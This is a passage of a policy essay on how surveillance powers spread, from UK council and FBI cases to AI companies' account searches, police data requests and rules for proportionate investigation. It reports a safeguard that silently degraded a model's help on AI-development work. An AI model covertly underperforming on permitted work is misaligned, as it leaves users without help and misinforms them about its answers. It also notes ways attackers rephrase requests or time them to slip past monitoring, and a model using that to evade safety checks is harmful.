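In February 2008, Poole Borough Council suspected that Jenny Paton had lied about where she lived to get her child into a popular school. Its staff secretly followed the family and their car for three weeks and went through their rubbish. In the Investigatory Powers Tribunal case *Paton v Poole Borough Council* (2010), the council argued that the surveillance was necessary to detect crime and a proportionate way to check her account. The tribunal disagreed and ruled that investigating a possibly fraudulent school application was not a proper purpose under the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act (RIPA), as Panopticon's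 *Landmark IPT Decision on Local Authority's Use of RIPA* explains.

Local Government Lawyer's *Local authority loses school catchment surveillance case* reported that Poole apologized and stopped using the Act to check school applications. But UK Human Rights Blog's *Spying on school parents was unlawful and breach of human rights* (2010) warned that the ruling might not stop other councils from spying on families for similar reasons. Garner (2010) reported in *Council illegally spied on family during row over catchment area* that councils had used covert surveillance more than 8,500 times in two years.

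Parliament tightened the rules in 2012. Since then, councils have needed a magistrate's approval, and the suspected offence must usually carry a prison sentence of at least six months. According to IPCO, the official watchdog, councils authorized this kind of surveillance at a rate of about 310 times a year in 2017. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019* shows that the number then stayed slightly above 300.

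That is a fall of more than 90%, but the new law probably doesn't explain all of it, because authorizations also fell among police and other law enforcement agencies, which didn't need a magistrate's approval. Theirs went from about 20,000 a year to about 6,000 over the decade to 2017.

Restricting a legal power also works only if people seek authorization to use it. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *X v. Local Authority* (2008) describes a council that hid a camera on a shared balcony for 28 days to find out whose dog was fouling it. The council never sought authorization under the Act, and the camera didn't identify the culprit.

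### FBI searches for Americans

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act was meant for watching foreigners abroad. It let the National Security Agency collect their messages without individual warrants. The agency also collected messages from Americans in touch with them, and the FBI could search part of the collection for an American's name or email address.

The FBI's use of a foreign intelligence tool spread to new people and, in some searches, to ordinary crime. The FBI ran almost 3 million searches of Americans' data in 2021, according to The Record's *New data shows increase in FBI searches of Americans’ data last year* (2026). It had used the data to look for information on people charged over the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, on the George Floyd protests and on a member of the House Intelligence Committee.

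But the 2021 total exaggerates the problem. *FBI Warrantless Searches of US Persons under FISA Over Reported* (2022) explains that a few large batches contained about 1.9 million search terms for potential victims of foreign hackers. The Justice Department reviewed those batches and found that they followed the rules.

Searches fell to 119,383 in 2022 and 57,094 in 2023, after the FBI changed its own systems so that searches no longer included this data by default and agents had to choose to include it. In April 2024, Congress banned most searches meant only to find evidence of a crime and made prior approval a legal requirement. The FBI ran 5,518 searches in the following reporting year and 7,413 the year after, according to ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026).

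Congress widened the programme in the same law to let it collect information about international drug trafficking. A court refused the government's first application because the rules for handling Americans' data weren't strict enough, then approved an amended version in April 2025. Lawmakers voted for this new purpose and judges reviewed it, so the change wasn't imperceptible in Koops's sense.

PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), by the staff of a federal privacy board, found that searches involving politicians, journalists, religious groups and similar subjects rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. This rise would not have been visible in the total number of searches. Searches to meet legal duties in court cases, such as giving evidence to defendants, also rose from 113 to 1,081, but these can protect the accused.

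The staff report also found that 98.5% of the FBI's searches for Americans complied with the rules between April and November 2024. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) notes that the board lacked the three members it needs for a quorum. The Cato Institute (2026) adds that the FBI's director closed the bureau's internal auditing office in May 2025, though the Justice Department still audits every search for an American.

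Strict limits can also prevent useful searches. The board's staff heard that paperwork, repeated audits and fear of punishment for mistakes were discouraging FBI employees from searching, and worried that the bureau could miss threats as a result. An AI company that disciplined reviewers for every unnecessary search might have the same problem.

Section 702 expired in June 2026. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Democrats had refused to renew it after President Trump chose Bill Pulte as acting director of national intelligence, because they feared he would use the data as a weapon. The rules for searching hadn't changed, but lawmakers didn't trust the person who would now apply them. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that collection can continue until March 2027 under existing court orders.

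### Contact tracing and image matching

Singapore launched TraceTogether, a contact-tracing system, in March 2020. Its app and tokens recorded which users had been near each other, and the government promised to use the records only to trace coronavirus infections. In January 2021, when nearly 80% of residents had joined, a minister told parliament that police could also obtain the records for criminal investigations. They had already done so in a murder case.

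After a public outcry, parliament passed a law in February 2021 that limited police use to seven categories of serious crime. The law still permitted a use that the government had originally ruled out. The government shut the system down two years later and deleted the records, except for those from the murder case.

Hash-matching has spread from one kind of material to another. Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA in 2009 to recognize known images of child sexual abuse. In December 2016, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed to share hashes of terrorist images and videos. At first, the shared list mainly covered material from groups such as Islamic State and al-Qaeda. After a gunman livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019, the companies began sharing hashes of attackers' own footage.

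Nothing has stopped this expansion, and there is a good case for it, since copies of the Christchurch video spread faster than people could remove them. But the new material is harder to judge, because a journalist and a recruiter may post the same execution video. The software recognizes the file as reliably as before, but a match is much weaker evidence about the person who posted it.

### Has safety monitoring spread at AI companies?

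Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a safeguard that most users didn't know about. It limited the model's effectiveness on requests about developing frontier AI, such as building the systems that train large models. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the description of this safeguard from the model's 319-page system card, a safety document. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic applied the limits silently and that their discovery caused a backlash among AI researchers.

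The main reason Anthropic gave for the safeguard was that recent models can speed up their own development. It also wrote that using Claude to develop competing models already broke its terms of service, and that the safeguard would avoid helping the people most willing to break those terms. The first reason concerns safety, while the second also serves Anthropic's business interests, because Anthropic builds frontier models itself. The safeguard served both purposes, so its existence doesn't show which mattered more.

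Anthropic apologized and said it had "made the wrong tradeoff". In a notice to developers quoted by WinBuzzer (2026), it promised that flagged requests would visibly go to an older model, Opus 4.8, as requests about biology and hacking already did. Willison, writing about *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this kind of restriction altogether.

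The backlash ended the secrecy but left the new purpose in place. Visibility still matters a lot. If a student training a small model gets a poor answer because of a hidden safeguard, she will probably blame herself or the model. If she can see that a safeguard intervened, she can complain, and enough complaints may show that it catches the wrong people.

WinBuzzer also reports that Fable 5's design allowed Anthropic to degrade or alter answers without notice when it suspected distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs). Distillation can be a safety problem if the copy lacks the original's safeguards. It also lets a rival save money at Anthropic's expense, so Anthropic would want to stop it even if the copy were safe.

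These safeguards act on what users ask. The reports don't describe Anthropic opening account histories to find competitors, so they show that screening has spread to a new purpose, but not that investigative screening has.

Anthropic's enforcement of its regional restrictions provides evidence closer to an investigation. In the venom and toxin cases described earlier, Anthropic began by looking into possible biological danger and ended by closing accounts for breaking those restrictions. The rule already existed and the users had broken it, so this doesn't necessarily show that search powers spread. But if Anthropic wouldn't have searched those accounts just to check their location, the biology search let it enforce a rule that wouldn't have justified the same search. Anthropic can reply that it restricts regions partly for security reasons, which makes the two purposes harder to separate.

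Anthropic extended its searches to new people in a 30-day sweep of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions. It selected users by their institution instead of by an alarming request. OpenAI may also extend its safety summaries to biology and hacking. It has announced this possibility, which makes the change easier to challenge, but users can't easily tell when it takes effect.

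The clearest example of a commercially motivated search is still Microsoft's 2012 search of a blogger's Hotmail account. No public evidence shows that OpenAI or Anthropic has used a safety investigation to target advertising, set prices or learn a customer's business plans. That is only weak reassurance, since outsiders would rarely learn of such use.

### Police demands for chat logs

A company that keeps its own purposes narrow can still hold records that other people want. Government requests to OpenAI for user data rose elevenfold between late 2024 and early 2026. The table's first row comes from OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* for that half-year, the second from its report for late 2025, and the third from its transparency page.

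| Period | Account details | Content of conversations | Emergency requests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 | 71 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 | 309 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 | 794 |

ChatGPT already had hundreds of millions of users in 2024, so user growth can't explain an elevenfold rise. Police have probably learned that chat logs are useful. Requests are still tiny in number compared with users, but the count leaves out US national security requests, which companies may report only in broad ranges. OpenAI's range for the second half of 2025 was 0 to 249.

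OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) requires valid legal process or a good-faith belief that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. In the second half of 2025, the company disclosed data for 62 of the 75 requests for content but only one of the ten emergency requests. OpenAI apparently doesn't accept every claim of an emergency, although it doesn't explain why it disclosed nothing in the other nine cases.

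Anthropic's *Government Requests Report* lists far fewer requests for the same months: two for content, 20 for account details and none for emergencies. Anthropic supplied data in response to both content requests and seven of the account requests. It also received seven requests to preserve data while officials sought legal authority to obtain it.

Lawyers in civil cases also want chat logs. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) describes a teenager who sued four social media companies, claiming that their platforms had harmed his mental health. The defence lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history, which included a question about his father's comment about a settlement. The article also cites a Washington Post review that found chatbot conversations in 12 public court cases over two years. In April, OpenAI (2026) published instructions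 for lawyers who want user data in civil cases, and said it would notify users first where that was legal and appropriate.

A rise in police requests isn't proof of abuse, since a judge may have excellent reasons to grant a warrant. But the rise does mean that a moderator's decision to keep records can have consequences the moderator doesn't control. As of 2025, Anthropic's published rules let the company keep a flagged conversation for up to two years and the associated safety scores for up to seven. If a classifier wrongly flags the virologist, a detective who later obtains the record may not know that the flag was a mistake, even if the company does.

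### How much do these cases prove?

The historical cases are not a fair sample of monitoring powers. People write about Poole because the council followed a family over a school place, but nobody writes about a council that used its powers only on serious fraud. We therefore can't estimate how likely a new power is to spread by counting famous cases. The sample is also biased the other way, because the best-hidden misuse never becomes a case. Poole told Paton about the surveillance only after it had finished, and a council that said nothing might never have faced a complaint.

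Companies also sometimes abandon a power because they expect it to spread. In August 2021 Apple announced a plan for iPhones to compare each photo with known child abuse images before uploading the photo to its cloud service. Critics warned that governments could order Apple to look for other images, such as political ones. Apple postponed the plan within a month and dropped it in December 2022. This is evidence that public pressure can stop a power, but it doesn't show whether the critics' prediction was right, because Apple never switched the system on.

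Expanding a search power can also be justified. After Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI had good reason to reconsider when it calls the police, just as the Christchurch attack was a good reason to look for attackers' videos. A company can distinguish this from creep by justifying the new use as if it were a new power, rather than just pointing out that it already has the data. The EU's purpose limitation rule requires something similar.

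The cases are more useful for showing how spread happens. In these cases, the data already existed, searching it again took little effort, and the people who wanted to search could often decide for themselves whether they had good enough reason. All three conditions apply to an AI company that stores conversations and searches them with its own software. Spread is therefore a realistic danger, even though the record at AI companies is short and contains only one clear example of a hidden new purpose.

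How fast people corrected the problem also varied a lot. Councils kept broad powers for 12 years, while Singapore's parliament acted within a month and Anthropic within days. In both quick cases, the change became public and people could respond by using the service less. If a moderator searches accounts secretly, users won't know to object.

### Do people censor themselves?

Surveillance can lead people whom nobody searches to avoid lawful reading or questions because someone might be watching. Researchers call this a chilling effect. In the best-known study, the legal scholar Jonathon Penney (2016) examined Wikipedia traffic before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's disclosures about the National Security Agency became news.

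Penney selected 48 articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, using a list of keywords that the Department of Homeland Security monitored. He compared the articles' monthly views over 32 months and found that they fell by about 20% after the disclosures. Views had been rising before June 2013 and declined afterwards, which suggested that the effect lasted. Comparison groups of other articles didn't show the same sharp change.

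News events could explain part of the fall. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have raised interest in terrorism just before the disclosures, and that interest would have dropped anyway. The page counts also left out mobile readers, some of whom may have switched from computers to phones. Penney's comparison groups help with this problem, because readers of other articles were switching too, but they help less with the effect of the news. A study of Google searches by Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker also found a decline in sensitive searches after June 2013, though a smaller one. The same few weeks of news could also have affected that result.

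Nobody appears to have published a comparable study of chatbot users. OpenAI could attempt one with its own data by comparing how often people asked about sensitive subjects before and after its referrals became news, with cooking or travel questions as a control. But a fall in questions about violence could mean that dangerous people had given up, that frightened people had stopped asking for help, or that both had moved to a model running on their own computers.

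Many users may not be holding back yet because they don't know who can read their chats. Mike Morgan, whose firm represented the teenager, said that a 15-year-old may tell a chatbot things he wouldn't tell a therapist or parent, without realizing that an expert's report could include them. More openness about searches would let people protect themselves, but it could also make them more cautious. That added caution is a poor reason for secrecy, since people who discover hidden searches may react more strongly than people who knew about them from the start.

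Even a small effect would matter because so many people use these services. Suppose, in the example of a million users, that news of the 5,009 investigations leads 1% of all users to avoid one useful question each, and that each lost answer does one unit of harm, a twentieth of the harm of refusing the virologist. The total harm is 10,000 units, or about 2 per investigation. The moderator could accept that, since an investigation is worthwhile if the intrusion does less than about 15 units of harm. If 10% of users held back, the harm would be about 20 units per investigation, and the moderator would do better not to investigate at all.

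## What rules would keep an investigation proportionate?

A reviewer has to decide whether to open someone's account before knowing what is in it, sometimes within minutes. Rules can settle much of that decision in advance and leave a record that someone else can check. The rules proposed here hold a company's reviewers to the standards that courts and philosophers set for searches.

### Before and during a search

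A company should write down what has to happen before a reviewer may move to each level of search. The table lists one possible set of triggers.

| Level | What would justify it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Request | Nothing; software checks every request | Use the result only to choose an answer or move to level 2 |
| 2. Conversation | The request could contribute to serious harm, or contains a threat | This conversation only |
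| 3. Account history | A specific fact suggests that this user is dangerous, or the user prefers a search to a refusal | Recent messages on the same subject |
| 4. Linked accounts | There is strong evidence that someone banned for serious misuse has returned, or level 3 reveals part of a dangerous project | Confirm the link before reading anything |
| 5. External traces | The decision depends on a claim that an outside source can confirm | That claim only |

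Written triggers prevent searches based on a hunch or on the group a user belongs to. For example, the moderator could not open the virologist's history just because her institute has a military name. A careful attacker, though, may never do anything that meets the trigger for level 3. The moderator can still give that person a partial answer, but the moderator will miss some attackers whom a wider search would have caught.

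OpenAI publishes the order of its review but no threshold for each step. Companies also disclose little about the most serious step, a report to the police. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 public documents from six American AI companies with a set of conditions for such reports. No company disclosed which facts decide whether it makes a report, and none required an identifiable target.

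OpenAI came closest, as the only company to limit referrals to imminent risks to people's safety and to state that a human decides. But its later privacy policy lets it share data with governments for other reasons, including to protect property, and OpenAI doesn't specify which document takes priority. Cheon and colleagues judged only what the companies publish, so the internal rules may be stricter.

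A moderator should also stop searching once it has answered the question that justified the search. To do this, it must write the question down first, for example "Does this institute employ her?" Otherwise, a search about a virus can end up turning up details of the user's marriage. The moderator should choose the least intrusive source, which isn't always the one at the lowest level. If that source doesn't answer the question fully, the moderator can give a partial answer instead of searching further.

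Investigators who stop early can miss evidence. For example, eight of the nine accounts that Anthropic tied to a Russian drone team contained only ordinary freelance work. OpenAI's process partly follows the rule of stopping early, because a reviewer can dismiss a flag before anyone looks deeper.

Limiting a search by date and subject protects the rest of the account. Software could retrieve the last 30 days of messages about viruses and leave everything else closed. This would miss someone who spreads a project over many months. It could also hide an innocent explanation, such as notes for a thriller that the second user made in the spring. A reviewer should therefore be able to extend the period by giving a written reason, which may be to look for evidence of innocence. European privacy law already requires companies to use no more data than they need, but Cheon and colleagues found that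 only Microsoft says it limits how much it hands over in referrals.

The moderator should consider refusing or asking a question before it opens a user's history. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows a version of this. A user who asked the standard model for code to exploit a known software flaw could get a notice that the chat had been flagged, with a suggestion to rephrase the request or apply for authorized access. The user could then respond without a reviewer opening the account, although the advice to rephrase also helps an attacker look for wording that passes.

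The rule needs an exception for cases where someone else is in immediate danger and a question might make the user hide a plan.

### After a search

A human should review the evidence before the company bans someone for suspected bad intentions or reports them to the police. Reviewing every ban would be expensive. Anthropic closed about 63,000 accounts a day in the first half of 2026, and at ten minutes each, reviewing them all would take about 1,300 people working eight-hour days. The company can reasonably let software close a network of thousands of fake accounts, which leaves reviewers more time for cases involving real people.

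Human review fails if the reviewer just accepts the software's assessment. For serious cases, a second reviewer could judge the messages without seeing the first reviewer's conclusion. The company could also test its reviewers by adding harmless conversations that look alarming to their caseload.

Users need notice, reasons and a way to appeal, or they can't correct a mistake, such as being wrongly linked to a stranger. European and Quebec law provide some of this for certain decisions, but a search that ends without a penalty may leave the user with nothing to appeal. Cheon and colleagues recommend telling users about a police referral once the risk has passed. None of the six companies says it does this, but five say they generally notify users when a government requests users' data.

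A company could notify users after a human reviewer has read their account history. The notice would upset some users who had been cleared, and a real attacker would learn that something had drawn attention. Delaying the notice and leaving out the exact signal that prompted the search would make it less useful to attackers. Appeals should go to someone who wasn't involved in the decision, and a banned user should keep access to the conversations that might clear them.

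When a reviewer clears someone, the company should delete the copied messages and remove the flag from that person's record. Otherwise an old mistake could count against the virologist for years under retention periods like Anthropic's. But early deletion could destroy evidence that someone is slowly testing the safeguards. It would also make audits harder, so the company should keep a short entry without the user's name or messages.

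A log should record who ran each search, which trigger they relied on, what kinds of data they read and what they did next. An outside auditor could check a random sample, including searches that found nothing. The auditor would need to see some of the underlying messages, with names removed, before they are deleted. Audits could reveal whether reviewers had begun to search for competitors or shared subscriptions, and would produce the error rates that companies don't publish. But audits can also make staff too cautious, as happened at the FBI.

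Regulators of AI services have so far relied more on questioning companies than on inspecting their logs. *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* describes how eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, required four AI companion providers to explain their safety systems in detail in October 2025. This is more detail than most companies volunteer, but a company's account of its own process can't show whether a particular search was justified. The Canadian privacy commissioners had the same problem when OpenAI refused to let them examine its systems.

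### Looking for patterns in many chats

Some dangers show up across many accounts, and a company can look for them without starting from any one person. Anthropic introduced a tool for this, Clio, in December 2024. A Claude model summarizes each conversation in a large sample, with instructions to leave out names and other private details. Software then groups summaries with similar meanings. Claude gives each group a title and description and arranges the groups under broader headings.

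Clio discards groups with too few users or conversations, and Claude checks the descriptions of the remaining groups for anything that could identify a person. An analyst might see that several hundred people asked for help with grant applications about viruses, but not that the virologist was one of them.

Anthropic has also used Clio to catch offenders. *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes an operation that ran more than 100 social media bots for clients in several countries, and a separate fraud that targeted job seekers. Anthropic's investigators used Clio, hierarchical summarization and classifiers to find and ban the accounts behind such cases. Anthropic doesn't specify what each tool contributed, but a ban applies to an account, so at some point investigators moved from patterns to particular users. That step should require its own trigger, because the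 privacy protection ends there.

Clio is suited to finding spam and fraud because they produce many similar conversations. It is poorly suited to finding a lone bioweapons developer because the rule that keeps small groups from being identified also hides that person. Software still reads everyone's messages, which Munch would count as an inquiry if the company is looking for offenders. A company could also use Clio to study its own mistakes. If several hundred flagged conversations turned out to be about crime fiction, it could correct the classifier without investigating any of the writers.

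### Monitoring the answers

Another approach is to watch what the model writes instead of what the user types. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) propose this for psychological harm in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, a Microsoft study from November. They chose eight model behaviours that might contribute to such harm, including claiming to have emotions, encouraging users to become attached and helping someone spy on another person.

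Their best detector has two stages. A simple classifier picks out answers that might contain one of the behaviours, and a language model then judges them. On human-labelled examples, 86% of the detector's flags were correct on average, and it found 76% of the behaviours. On a sample of ordinary chats, the first stage cut calls to the more expensive language model by 97%.

The detector was less reliable on real conversations with AI companions, where an estimated 76% of its flags were correct. When the language model worked alone, it often flagged answers as claims to have a body. More than three-quarters of those answers contained role-play stage directions, so the model may have mistaken fiction for fact. A moderator could make the same mistake when reading the second user's thriller.

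Akpinar and colleagues didn't test their method on weapons or violence, but a company could adapt the idea by checking whether an answer contains usable steps for making a toxin. If it doesn't, the company has less reason to investigate the person who asked. Existing biology classifiers do part of this check. The approach protects the virologist from judgements about her character and catches a harmful answer whatever the user's motive.

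Checking only the model's answers would not protect the former manager, because the evidence is in what the man typed. The danger would remain even if the model refused him. Answers also reveal a lot about questions. For example, advice about living with depression suggests that the user has it. Akpinar and colleagues therefore recommend restricting access to the results and deleting them when they are no longer needed. They warn against using the flags to judge particular users or conversations, so a company that used them to start investigating accounts would be ignoring the method's main safeguard.

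### Letting users prove who they are

Under trusted access, users who need a risky capability apply for it in advance, so the company doesn't have to look into them secretly after a suspicious request. OpenAI launched such a scheme for cybersecurity in February 2026.

In May, OpenAI had three levels of access. In its published examples, the standard GPT-5.5 refused to write code that exploited a known flaw but offered to help detect and fix it. For an approved user, the same model wrote the code but refused to run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which was available to a smaller group, ran the attack on a test service. OpenAI says it still blocks activity such as stealing passwords and attacking other people's systems, even for approved users.

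The scheme is now called Daybreak and has had two tiers since August. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, members of Daybreak Blue use general models for defensive work, while members of Daybreak Red also get models trained for cybersecurity. OpenAI has separate application forms for individuals, businesses and governments. Under the June rules, applicants might have to describe their organization and planned work and provide evidence of who they are, and approval wasn't automatic. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that the newest model, GPT-6 Cyber, went first to a few approved customers.

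Anthropic has been more restrictive. In April 2026 it was giving only about 40 organizations access to its Mythos Preview model, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). A group that small is easier to supervise, but it leaves out nearly everyone who could use the model for defence.

A similar scheme for biology could spare many researchers an investigation. In the example of a million users, 10,000 biologists received 4,000 false flags. If 80% of the biologists joined a trusted access scheme that cleared their flags, the moderator would have 3,200 fewer innocent people to investigate. It would have to check the 8,000 who joined, but they would know about the check and could decline it. One check could also prevent false flags for years.

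An identity check doesn't rule out bad intentions, however. A real scientist can work for a weapons programme, and a criminal can steal or rent an approved account. OpenAI partly addresses theft by requiring members with access to its most permissive models to use stronger account security. The company still has to monitor approved users, though it can set a higher threshold for a search.

### Who would be left out?

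Critics object that identity checks burden everyone and that they exclude people who are poor, foreign or anonymous. The first objection is strong against a rule requiring every chatbot user to show a passport, but much weaker against Daybreak, because people who want help with a cover letter don't need to apply.

The second part is harder to answer. An independent researcher may have no employer to vouch for her. A dissident who studies government spyware may have good reason not to give an American company his name. Once a company knows its users' nationalities, a government can order it to exclude some of them. In June 2026, President Trump barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both models offline, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. The administration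 also approved the first customers for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, though OpenAI objected to making such approval the long-term default.

A company can reduce the exclusion by accepting several kinds of evidence. A university, a professional body or a record of responsibly reported software flaws could support an applicant who has no credit card or large employer. An institute could also confirm that a user works on a certain project without giving the company her name. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* offers another route, in which approved partners use the models on a customer's behalf. The customer doesn't need direct access but probably has to pay the partner.

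Some people would still be unable to qualify, so trusted access is fair only if it is limited to a small set of dangerous capabilities and everyone else still gets partial answers. A reviewer must also not treat missing verification as evidence of guilt, because the scheme would then stop being voluntary.

### Would published triggers help offenders?

If a company announces that it looks through a user's account after the user names a victim and a date, someone planning an attack can leave out both. Companies have good reason to worry about this, especially with patient attackers who read the rules and could respond to a published 30-day limit by waiting 31 days.

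A company can explain what justifies a search without revealing how it detects those facts. For police referrals, Cheon and colleagues would have companies publish which facts matter, such as a target, a weapon or a date, but not the detection algorithm. They would also allow a referral without a named target or date if the user had made concrete preparations and a human had confirmed that the user intended to attack and had a realistic chance of carrying it out. Publishing that exception would give users less reason to leave out a date to avoid referral.

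A company could publish the kind of evidence each level of search requires, who decides, how to appeal, and how often searches clear people. It could keep its keywords, score thresholds, account-linking signals and exact time limits secret, provided an auditor sees them. Attackers would learn a little from the published rules, but skilled ones already avoid stating a harmful purpose, and many people who type threats aren't trying to hide them. Innocent users would gain much more, because they could find out what the company may read and challenge a search that broke its rules.

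Proposals for regulating threats of violence also favour disclosure. The NYU Center on Tech Policy's *Between 998 and 911* would require chatbot companies to publish and follow a policy on violent planning, but would not impose a general duty to monitor users. Referrals would cover credible, specific and imminent threats, and humans would review them. In *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, the Canadian law professor Robert Diab focuses more on who writes the rules. He wants mental health and police experts to help design the protocols, and opposes imposing duties on companies without guidance on how to carry them out. A company could combine the two approaches by having such experts write its triggers and then publishing them.

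### The three users

The virologist has asked for help that could be dangerous, so the moderator may read the conversation around her request (level 2). If it is still unsure, it should ask her about the project and offer to check her answer with her institute. That check is a level 5 search, but it covers only one claim and she knows about it. The moderator may open her history only if she prefers this to a refusal or if a specific fact gives it more reason to suspect her than it has to suspect other virologists. If nobody can confirm the project, the moderator should give her a partial answer.

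The strongest objection comes from people who fear a state weapons programme. Its scientists would have real jobs and their institute would vouch for them, so a job check would clear the most dangerous applicants. This is a serious weakness, but opening an applicant's history wouldn't fix it, because a scientist in such a programme may sincerely believe that the work is defensive. It would be better to withhold the most dangerous details even from researchers whose jobs the company has confirmed, unless someone independent of the institute supervises the work, although this would hinder some vaccine research.

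The man who typed that he will kill his former manager on Friday has named a victim and a day. A human should read the conversation at once and, unless it shows that he is joking or writing fiction, may then open his recent history (level 3). The search should cover messages about the manager, weapons, plans for Friday and any novel he is writing. The reviewer shouldn't search his social media, which would take time and probably add little. If the threat still looks credible, the company should send the police the relevant messages and enough information to find him.

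The company should call the police immediately if Friday is only hours away. Some people would call immediately in any case, since the manager bears the risk of any delay and a reviewer isn't trained to judge who is violent. But reading the conversation and recent history should take less than an hour, and could spare a novelist a visit from armed officers. The company should set a deadline so the review doesn't last through a weekend, and a reviewer who is still seriously worried at the deadline should make the report.

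The newcomer should get help with the cover letter after a check of the request alone (level 1). Her shared payment card is no reason to read anything else. If the company banned the other user for something minor, it can wait to see whether she asks for anything risky. If it banned that user for threatening violence, it may check whether the two accounts belong to the same person (level 4), starting with payment and device records. If it still can't tell, it can ask her to show that she isn't the banned user.

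The narrower check covers only the few bans where a return could lead to deaths, and it lets an innocent sister who shares a banned user's card finish her job application while the company confirms who she is. Because the Tumbler Ridge shooter had a second account, someone who lost a relative there might want a stricter rule that blocks every account sharing a card with a banned user. That rule would also shut out sisters, flatmates and colleagues, and a returning attacker could avoid it by using a different card.
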